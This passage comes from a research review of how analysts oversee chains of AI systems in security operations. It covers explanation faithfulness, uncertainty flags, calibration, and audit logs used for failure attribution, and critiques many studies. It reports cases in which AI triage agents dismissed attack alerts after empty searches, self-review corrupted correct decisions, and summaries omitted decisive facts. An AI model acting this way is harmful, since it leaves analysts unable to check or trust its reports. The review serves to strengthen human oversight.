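Analysts often see even less than the trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of the traces. They also cite a study in which people who saw only one explanation rated unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as genuine ones. An analyst who reads only the rationale is unlikely to notice an omission.

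*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses a weaker definition of faithfulness, which only requires the reasoning to reliably support the output. The recommender's rationale easily meets this definition, because a vendor's ownership of the address supports closing the case.

In a chain, even a fully faithful rationale can contain an error from an earlier step. The recommender proposed closing the case because the lookup had wrongly attributed the address to a vendor, and its rationale accurately gives that attribution as the reason. To find the mistake, the analyst would need the lookup's evidence. They would also need the log reader's output to learn about the program's name.

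Displaying a rationale from every system would help only partly. If each of five systems gives a faithful rationale 90% of the time and their failures are independent, all five rationales are faithful in 59% of cases. The analyst would also have five rationales to read, and the summariser's rationale would probably not list what it had left out.

### Explanations that analysts don't open

A pilot in a working security team suggests that analysts may not look at explanations at all. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues added an explanation tool to software that the team's 11 analysts already used. An AI model classified files as malicious or benign, and the tool displayed the ten features that most influenced each verdict. The researchers recorded the analysts' clicks for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it.

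The model triggered 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them to events for further investigation. They opened the older explanation display in two of the nine events before the change, and the new tool in two of the eight after it. Only one analyst answered the researchers' survey about trust.

Part of the reason was practical, since the tool sat in a collapsible menu in a separate program and some analysts had missed the training. But the researchers also concluded that they themselves had misunderstood the analysts' job. Analysts wanted to know whether the file was malicious, and they could find out faster by examining the file itself or consulting other detectors than by working out why one detector had reached its verdict. The people who maintained the model were more interested in checking its outputs, and the three whom the researchers interviewed all wanted a confidence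 figure, which was missing.

The abstract also states that the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but the paper provides almost no evidence on this. The published results measure whether analysts agreed with the model, not whether they were correct. Analysts opened an explanation in only four events. The model's verdict was "uncertain" in one, and the analysts agreed with it in the other three. The pilot is good evidence that this team ignored this tool, but it can't show what would have happened if the analysts had used it.

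Analysts nevertheless say they want explanations. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. The interviewees preferred short summaries, known signs of attack and clear next steps over details of how a model worked. They also wanted facts about their own organisation, such as how important a machine was or how similar incidents had ended. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." Less experienced analysts were likely to value guidance that seemed obvious to senior analysts, who wanted technical detail for later investigations.

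These are useful findings about what people would like to see, but they don't show that people decide better when they see it. One result suggests a danger, because participants were willing to accept the output of less accurate systems if the explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. The rationale in the update-server variant would meet both conditions.

Rastogi and colleagues also propose a curve in which trust rises with the amount of explanation up to a point and then falls. They derived it by assigning trust scores to interview statements, so it describes opinions and can't show how much detail produces the best decisions. In a small pilot, their own interface reduced average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or what share of alerts they judged correctly.

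Long explanations also take effort to read. In user studies in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the raw traces of DeepSeek R1 as less interpretable than summaries, explanations written afterwards or step-by-step solutions known to be correct. Raw traces also required the most mental effort and caused the most frustration. A tired analyst with many alerts waiting would have good reason to skip them.

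### Whether readers can spot a wrong answer

Palod and colleagues studied how people judge AI answers when they can see the reasoning. The participants had finished secondary school and knew enough to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian entrance exam, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

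Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer, and the other four also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The table's third column is calculated from the published accuracy and the equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
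|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The paper concludes that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But its results are more favourable to the full trace, because acceptance of right answers was 15 points higher with the trace than with the answer alone, while acceptance of wrong answers was only two points higher. The paper also claims that traces increased false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was 42% in the group that saw the trace and 47% in the group that saw no explanation, the highest of any group.

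Readers shown arguments on both sides were as accurate as readers shown the full trace, but they rejected more right answers and accepted fewer wrong ones. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, readers of the trace rejected 24 of the right ones and accepted 55 of the wrong ones. Readers of both arguments rejected 32 and accepted 47. Showing arguments on both sides is therefore the better choice if accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it often does when the recommendation is to close a case.

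The differences are small, though. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the six-point gap between showing arguments on both sides and showing the answer alone amounts to about six judgements. The participants also couldn't look anything up, much like an analyst who sees only the recommender's paragraph and can't open the logs.

For the payroll server, the argument against closing could include the fact that no other machine in the company contacts this supposed vendor. The detector had reported this, but the recommender could use it only if the summary still contained it.

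Readers may need to find the step where an error began, as well as notice that something is wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tests this harder task. An analyst who sees only the recommender's reasoning can't trace the error to the lookup, however carefully they read.

### A comparison of explanation styles in alert triage

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested explanations on a task much closer to the payroll case. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with IT security backgrounds triaged simulated alerts with AI recommendations. They triaged four alerts with each of four displays: a confidence bar, a rationale of two or three sentences, a counterfactual, and a hybrid with a confidence bar and a rationale they could open. Two senior analysts had checked the answer key beforehand.

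| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0 to 100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 23% |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the counterfactual and hybrid displays than with confidence or a rationale alone. The four-point difference between the counterfactual and the hybrid, about four of the 96 decisions per display, was not significant.

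Participants also read the rationales quickly, and novices in particular sometimes accepted them uncritically. When shown the confidence bar, 42% said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. Rajhans also warns that simple "high risk" and "low risk" labels led people to accept or reject recommendations too early. The experiment can't support that warning, because such labels were deliberately left out of its displays.

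The study is weak evidence for any general ranking of explanation styles. Every group saw an explanation, so even the hybrid's 82% might be no better than a bare recommendation would have produced. The paper doesn't report how often the AI was wrong, or how often participants accepted its wrong recommendations, so it can't separate over-reliance from under-reliance. It calls one measure "trust calibration", but this is a questionnaire score for how much participants trusted the system. It also describes participants' changes of mind with the hybrid as justified, although its definition counts every change, including those from right to wrong.

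Each alert took about 20 seconds, while the analysts in Banstola and colleagues' field study took a median of 11.5 minutes per ticket. Rajhans also works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. A larger independent study would need to include recommendations known to be wrong and a group that sees no explanation.

### Making the check cheaper

Older research helps to explain these mixed results. Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Bansal and colleagues that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often whether or not it was right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. They had people solve mazes with advice that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation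 made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze alone. They made little difference in easy mazes.

The same trade-off applies to an analyst. Let q be the probability that a check finds a mistake, v the value of finding it and c the cost of the check, with v and c both measured in minutes of work. Checking is worthwhile when

q · v > c

If one check in 20 finds a mistake, and catching it saves an hour of work, each check is worth up to three minutes of an analyst's time. That is long enough to look at the relevant log line, which takes one minute, but not to search the server's records, which takes ten. On the payroll server, a missed attack would do far more harm than losing an hour of work, so the longer search is worthwhile. The analyst may still skip it if most earlier checks found nothing.

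A written rationale does little to lower c, because an analyst who reads that the address belongs to a vendor still has to find the registry entry to check. Showing the entry itself lowers c, as the screenshots did in Banstola and colleagues' study, although an accurate copy can still show a false record.

Finding the right evidence can be hard even for experienced analysts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases from their own SOC. Using their usual tools and no AI, the analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was real and write down why.

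The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those. In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had triggered a false alarm. Eleven analysts recognised this, but only one correctly explained the cause. Many analysts complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or in the company's database of machines. The three best performers compared several log fields with that database instead of relying on a single field.

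Few explanations were marked correct, partly because the marking was strict and the analysts worked under time pressure. Moosmann and colleagues rejected vague answers such as "everything is normal", and some analysts may have understood the cause but described it badly. The right answer to one case is also unclear, because the paper lists it as a false alarm in a table but as a true alarm in a footnote.

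A well-written reason is weak evidence of a good decision, since a good decision can come with a poor written reason. Some participants copied the monitoring tool's output into the explanation field. An AI rationale would give them more convincing text to copy, which could improve their written explanations without improving their decisions.

If analysts struggle to find the relevant facts, software could show them those facts without recommending a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tests an assistant that selects the parts of an alert most likely to matter and shows how each supports or contradicts each possible type of attack. The researchers trained it on simulated analysts' choices because they lacked records from real analysts.

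Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts under each condition. With all the available features, they got 34 of 52 decisions right (65.4%). With only the features ContextBuddy selected, they got 45 right (86.5%) and took 24% less time. The gain is 21.1 percentage points, although the paper describes it as 21.1%. Their average trust in the explanations was slightly lower with the selected features (4.95 compared with 5.23), so the improvement did not depend on making people more trusting.

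Seven of the 11 additional correct decisions came from one kind of alert, a low-confidence false alarm from the underlying AI model. Nobody classified this kind correctly when shown all the features, but seven of 13 people did when shown only the selected ones. The result is promising for novices, but it comes from very few alerts and may not apply to professionals.

In another condition, participants could switch between ContextBuddy's selection and the full set of features, and accuracy fell back to 65.4%. This condition always came last, so fatigue may have contributed, but participants also said the two views sometimes suggested different conclusions and left them unsure which to follow.

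Hiding most of the evidence helped the novices, but it would hurt an analyst whenever the hidden part contained the decisive fact. The summariser in the payroll chain also selects what the analyst sees, and it left out the program's name. Designers could reduce this risk by requiring every selection to include certain facts, such as which program opened a connection and where the information about an address's owner came from, even if the AI system rates them as irrelevant.

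## Uncertainty flags

An uncertainty flag shows that an output may be wrong. It may be a percentage, a word such as "possibly" or a coloured mark. An analyst with 100 recommendations waiting won't have time to check each one against the logs, and flags can help them choose which ones to check.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. It doesn't guarantee discrimination, the tendency of wrong outputs to receive lower confidence than right ones. AUROC measures discrimination. Here, it is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one.

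A system that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is only 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same score, so its confidence doesn't help an analyst decide which recommendations to check.

Now suppose a system reports 99% for every right recommendation and 95% for every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and an analyst who knew the pattern could find every mistake. But the recommendations marked 95% are never right, so the calibration is terrible. Expected calibration error measures this by averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of similar scores. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right and each score forms its own group, the error is

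0.80 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.20 × |0 − 0.95| = 0.198

Adjusting scores against past cases can fix poor calibration but not poor discrimination, because two alerts with the same score will still have the same score after the adjustment. Discrimination therefore matters more when an analyst is choosing which alerts to check, while calibration matters when the analyst compares a probability with the threshold for acting.

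### How systems produce flags

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested this with 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was close. On the hardest version, they estimated a 34.2% chance, but the true chance was 9.6%.

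Reasoning models did much better on that test, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. But if the pattern persists, a SOC's flags would be least reliable on unusual alerts.

A second method uses the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer. A third runs the model several times and measures how often the answers agree. A fourth trains a separate predictor on past right and wrong answers, using the model's internal numbers or its reasoning text as input.

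*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares several methods of estimating confidence on one small model, Gemma 3 4B. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, word probabilities 0.701 and a separate predictor 0.805. The model gave nearly every answer top confidence, although only 57% were right. The paper also reports 0.999 for agreement across ten answers, but that score appears to count how many of the ten were correct, which can't be done in live use, where the correct answers aren't available.

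Stated confidence works better in larger reasoning models. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models on 17 tasks. The table gives their average AUROC and lists computer science separately because it is the closest subject to security.

| Method | Maths | Other science and technical subjects | Computer science alone | Humanities |
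|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.720 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.760 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, two runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.749 |
| Both combined, eight runs | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.787 | 0.770 |

The combined score is the average of agreement and stated confidence. If two runs both recommend closing a case with 90% confidence, the score is 0.95. If they disagree, agreement is 0.5 and the score drops to 0.70. The combined score from two runs did better than agreement or confidence alone from eight runs, so a team can get most of the benefit with only two runs.

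An earlier comparison, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), found agreement to be the best of three methods. Del and colleagues' results suggest that this finding doesn't hold for reasoning models. Another option for those models is *SELFDOUBT* (2026), which scores the hedging and checking in the reasoning text. Its AUROC rose from 0.77 with a 4-billion-parameter model to 0.84 with a 120-billion-parameter one. These results used raw reasoning traces, not summaries.

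None of these scores comes from alert triage. The closest security evidence concerns decisions instead. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tests five ways of organising a triage agent on 1,247 alerts, including a majority vote among several investigations. All five missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. When the agents' searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search as a reason to close the case, when it should have raised doubt because they might have searched in the wrong place.

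Asking the agent to review its own decision made matters worse. The review corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones.

### Whose doubt the flag measures

An uncertainty flag on the last system in a chain usually leaves out uncertainty from earlier systems. For example, the recommender reported 95% confidence but was correct about 70% of the time. Each method needs a different change to account for that earlier uncertainty.

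| Method | When used on the recommender alone | To cover upstream doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Reflects the lookup's doubt only if the summary mentions it | Include confidence in every hand-off |
| Word probabilities | Measures certainty about the recommender's own words | Keep the lookup's probabilities and combine them with the recommender's |
| Agreement | Every run reads the same summary | Rerun the whole chain |
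| Separate predictor | Sees only the recommender's text or internal numbers | Add upstream outputs and train it on whether the final recommendation was right |

Rerunning the whole chain would expose the near-tie, where the lookup gave three possible owners probabilities of 36%, 34% and 30%. If the lookup picks an owner at random with those probabilities, two runs will name different owners 66% of the time. For the confident lookup, with 95% on one owner, two runs will differ only 10% of the time. Rerunning just the recommender would not reveal this difference.

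Even rerunning the whole chain can't reveal that an outside record is false. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) addresses confident mistakes by also measuring disagreement between different models. On one set of questions, this raised AUROC for four of five small models, in one case from 0.645 to 0.75, and lowered it slightly for the fifth. In the payroll case, a second model would help only if it consulted a different registry.

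A separate predictor has a better chance of flagging that error, because it could learn that lookups of rare addresses are often wrong even when the lookup flags no uncertainty. It would need many past cases with known answers, which SOCs seldom have.

### A flag on 30 of 100 recommendations

In this invented example, 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and a flag marks 30.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
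|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| **Total** | **20** | **80** | **100** |

The flag's AUROC is 0.75, similar to the better single-run results above. Fewer than half of the flags are justified, but the flag is still useful. If checking an item always reveals any mistake in it, checking the 30 flagged items finds 14 mistakes, compared with an average of six for 30 items chosen at random.

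The danger is that the analyst will skip the 70 unflagged items, six of which are wrong. Suppose the analyst used to check all 100 items and caught 80% of the 20 mistakes, missing four. If they now check only the 30 flagged items and still catch 80% of the mistakes there, they catch about 11 and miss about nine overall. They do 70 fewer checks but miss more than twice as many mistakes.

A short check of the unflagged items may still be worthwhile. If catching a mistake saves an hour of work, a check that catches every mistake is worth up to 28 minutes on a flagged item and about five minutes on an unflagged one. The analyst could spend one minute checking the key log line for every recommendation and keep the ten-minute searches for flagged ones.

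Needless flags can also lead people to ignore the useful ones. If the analyst skips half the flags at random and checks nothing else, they find only seven of the 20 mistakes.

This problem gets worse as the chain improves. If only five of 100 recommendations were wrong and the flag still marked 70% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones, it would mark 3.5 wrong recommendations and 19 right ones on average. Only 16% of the flags would then be justified. A team that judges the flag by its share of false alarms might switch it off, even though it detects errors as well as before.

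### Tying the flag to the cost of a mistake

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes a display that shows a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation on whether to escalate. The paper weights a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, so the threshold for escalating is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%.

They tested the idea with two conventional detectors, a logistic regression and a random forest, on recorded network traffic. No people made any of the decisions. Fixed rules stood in for analysts using three displays:

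- The baseline rule escalated an alert when the detector's raw probability was at least 50%.
- The "misaligned" rule required a raw probability of at least 70%, to represent an analyst who misreads raw confidence.
- The "aligned" rule required a calibrated probability of at least 9%.

| Detector | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
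| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned rule cut the cost by factors of about 6 and 15, but this isn't evidence that the display improves analysts' decisions. The rules assume that people wait for 70% when they see raw confidence and follow advice to escalate at 9%, which is the behaviour a test of the display would have to measure. Lowering the threshold might account for most of the gain, since no condition applied the 9% threshold to raw probabilities. The paper also describes the misaligned rule as worse than the baseline, although its cost was slightly lower for the random forest.

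The uncertainty label did not change these results. It marked probabilities between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain, and a safety rule escalated all such alerts, but the 9% threshold already escalated them. When an alert has a 50% chance of being an attack, the analyst is unsure what happened, but the decision to escalate is easy with these costs. A label meant to identify hard decisions should mark probabilities near 9%.

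A SOC would need to recalibrate the probabilities for its own traffic because base rates differ. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners, which could test whether people follow the display.

### How people respond to expressed doubt

Readers often can't detect a model's doubt from its ordinary prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

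Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write versions that began with phrases such as "I am not sure". When they analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers were no more accurate, because most readers lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, theirs was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. An analyst who can open the server's logs is better able to correct a doubtful answer.

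The wording of an uncertainty flag can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". A programmer might treat "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" as interchangeable, but they can lead to different decisions.

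*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted its measures from an earlier experiment on first-person doubt, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from an AI system that was wrong on half of them. AI users who saw no expressions of doubt got 63.9% right. When half the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", accuracy rose to 72.8%. Impersonal wording such as "There is uncertainty, but" produced a smaller rise, to 67.9%, which was not significant. People without AI help did best, at 74.2%.

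The researchers assigned the phrases expressing doubt at random, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong. The improvement must have come from greater caution in general, which helps when half the advice is bad. With a chain that is right 90% of the time, the same caution could lead analysts to reject more good recommendations than bad ones. People still accepted about 48% of the wrong answers that began with first-person doubt.

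Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed flags on 192 people, again with medical questions and an AI system that answered half of them incorrectly. One group saw no flags. The other groups saw an uncertainty score for either the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word.

| Flag | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a source link | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
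| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

None of the flags significantly changed accuracy. Word-level flags made people agree with the AI more often, and step-level flags made them less likely to open a source or search the web. People may have treated the breakdown by step as enough of a check. The flags may also have been unreliable, because the researchers deliberately didn't select answers with reliable uncertainty scores. The three displays differed in layout and method as well as detail, so the study can't isolate the effect of detail.

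### Numbers, words and abstention

An analyst can compare a calibrated probability with a threshold for acting, such as a 40% chance of an attack, but can't do this reliably with "probably". But a number alone may have little effect. The score for the whole answer didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and in Rajhans's alert experiment, the confidence bar produced the lowest accuracy of the four displays. Words can change behaviour more, but they need consistent meanings and tend to be dropped at hand-offs.

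A system can also abstain, giving no recommendation and referring the case to a person. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) sets out two duties for such a system, to be right on the cases it handles and to refer the ones it would have got wrong. If the system in the invented example abstained on its 30 flagged cases, it would be right on 64 of the remaining 70, or 91%. Total correct decisions would rise above 80 only if the analyst got more than 16 of the 30 referred cases right, which could be difficult if those cases are hard for people too.

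When a system abstains, it gives analysts no doubtful recommendation to follow, but it may also withhold useful evidence. A better referral would name the missing fact. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes AIDA, a system of four agents that can do this. One agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a judge can request another round of evidence and specify what to look for. The judge also requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. In the payroll case, such a judge might request evidence of which program opened the connections before allowing the case to close.

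AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack-related alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five simpler approaches. But the test was narrow, because 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating everything from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack-related alerts and raised no false alarms, so the result doesn't show how well AIDA would recognise missing evidence in a more varied SOC.

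## Audit logs

If the chain keeps an audit log, an analyst who wants the program's name can look it up without relying on another AI system to ask for it. An audit log is a time-ordered record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and approvals, which lets other people check what happened. It has three main uses:

- **Checking a recommendation before acting.** The analyst has a few minutes and doesn't know whether anything is wrong.
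- **Finding the faulty step afterwards.** An engineer knows that the chain failed and may have hours to work out where.
- **Assigning responsibility.** A manager, auditor or court needs to know what each person saw and approved, as well as what the systems did.

A log that works well for an engineer may be useless to an analyst responding to an alert, so each use needs its own evidence.

### What the payroll log would have to contain

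In the update-server variant, a log that recorded only outputs would contain the false statement from the lookup but nothing to check it against. The table lists what the log entry for the lookup should include.

| Field | Example | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The registry's name and the date of its record | Try a second registry, or notice that the record is old |
| Time | When the lookup sent the query | See whether the record has changed since |
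| Exact query | The address as the lookup sent it | Notice a mistyped address |
| Raw response | The registry's full reply | Compare it with what the lookup reported |
| Model version | The model and its standing instructions | Find other cases that the same version handled |
| Later use | The log reader and summariser both used the owner's name | See that the whole case depends on one lookup |

The team can use the raw response to tell whether the registry itself listed a software vendor or listed someone else and the lookup misread the reply. These mistakes look identical in the output, but the first requires a second registry and the second requires a better lookup.

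The last field serves much the same purpose as the graph of claims that Xie and colleagues proposed. Similar entries for the other systems would reveal the summariser's omission, because the program's name would appear in the summariser's input but not in its output.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much logging each component's inputs helps to find the step that caused a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with everything that each component received and produced, and had an AI system search each record for the step at fault. With complete records, it found the right step in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without both the inputs and the description of how the system was set up. When it had complete records and could also rerun parts of the task, it found the right step in 33% of runs.

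### Finding the faulty step

Even with complete records, the search for the step that caused a failure usually ended at the wrong one. Researchers call this search "failure attribution", and much of their work on it uses the Who&When benchmark. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts marked the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success. This took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

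In the original tests with GPT-4o, the best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

Results reported in 2026 are much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a filter that learns what normal runs look like and passes the most unusual fifth of the steps, with their neighbours, to an AI judge. The best combination identified the right agent in 72.3% of all cases and the right step in 50.0%.

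*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the internal signals of a model with only 9 billion parameters. The table gives the share of Who&When failures in which each method found the exact step where the agents went wrong. The short logs average nine steps and the long ones average 29.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
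| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, reading step by step (2025) | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Small model's internal signals | 48% | 34% |
| Filter and AI judge | 59% | 31% |
| FAMAS, which replays runs and ranks suspicious actions | 24% | 41% |

These methods were tested on different subsets of the benchmark, so small differences between their scores mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that their test included only 28 long logs, so the 39% for Opus 4.8 represents 11 correct answers.

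One difficulty is that later steps can look worse than the step that caused them. In an example from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, an early wrong click takes an agent to an irrelevant web page, and the agent spends later steps on failed attempts to recover. In the payroll case, the proposal to close the alert would probably look more suspicious than the lookup's ordinary entry. Their method therefore passes some of the suspicion back upstream:

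adjusted score = own score + γ · average score of the later steps that depend on it

The average gives more weight to steps that depend more heavily on the earlier one, and γ sets how much of that average is added to the earlier step's score. Suppose the lookup scores 0.4, the steps that depend on it average 0.6, and γ is 0.5. The lookup's adjusted score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A recommender that scores 0.6 stays at 0.6 because no steps follow it, so the lookup becomes the most suspect step.

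A fault is also harder to trace when its cause is further from the visible symptom. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that GPT-5 found the cause of a data fault 88% of the time when it was one step from the symptom, but 67% when it was three steps away. The lookup is also three hand-offs upstream of the recommender. When a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, got the cause wrong, it usually stopped tracing at a point between the symptom and the cause.

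### How far to trust the attribution scores

A method may score well on some collections of failures without understanding the log. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step as the fault was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. In most failures in their own collection, the agent gave up, and the labelling convention put the fault near the end. When they replayed the runs, they could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures.

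Testing on planted errors can also overstate a method's accuracy. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that two trained classifiers were about 46 points more accurate on planted failures than on natural ones.

A method's accuracy on one collection of logs may not carry over to another. *FALAT* (2026) reports step accuracy of 46.0% on the short Who&When logs and 29.1% on the long ones. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) reports 2.8% for the same method on its own long runs, although the underlying models may differ. The best method in that test found the exact step in 24.1% of cases. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests on a newer version of Who&When because attribution on those runs was nearly saturated. Hand-offs between agents may therefore account for much of the remaining difficulty.

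A more practical test is whether the diagnosis fixes the problem. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, gave 13 recent models the logs of 62 failed back-office tasks, such as issuing refunds. Each model chose one step and a replacement action. The researchers restored the system to that point, made the change and let the original agent continue. They also replayed the agent's original action, to account for failures that would have disappeared on a second attempt:

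repair effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Grok 4.7 scored highest, with a repair effect of 51.3 points, but no difference between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Current models can therefore often find a useful repair, even though the logs averaged 66 steps.

Canale and Soulis also tested models before the outcome was known, which is closer to the analyst's position. Each model watched a run, saw every irreversible action before it happened and could replace one. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair effect on the failing runs was 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it read the finished log and knew the run had failed. The other three models tested both ways showed no significant difference. At least one model, then, was less able to prevent a failure than its skill at explaining one afterwards suggested.

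### What comparing traces reveals

A team can also look for errors by comparing the logs of two runs. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) compared 614 pairs of runs, using three language models and 32 tasks that involved files such as spreadsheets, images and recordings. In each pair, one run received clean information and the other received a damaged version, such as a table with swapped columns.

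They reduced each log to a sequence of events that recorded which agent acted, which tool it called and whether the call succeeded. They then calculated

distance = edits needed to turn one sequence into the other / length of the longer sequence

If a three-step run expands to nine steps but keeps the original three in order, the distance is 6/9, or 0.67. The table shows how often the damage changed the path, the outcome or both.

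| | Same path | Different path |
|---|---|---|
| **Same outcome** | 4.5% | 40.3% |
| **Different outcome** | 15.3% | 39.9% |

The outcome did not change in 44.8% of the runs, but nine in ten of those runs took a different path to it. At the median, the runs that took a different path used 1.5 times as much text as the clean run, so a team that looked only at outcomes would overestimate the system's stability.

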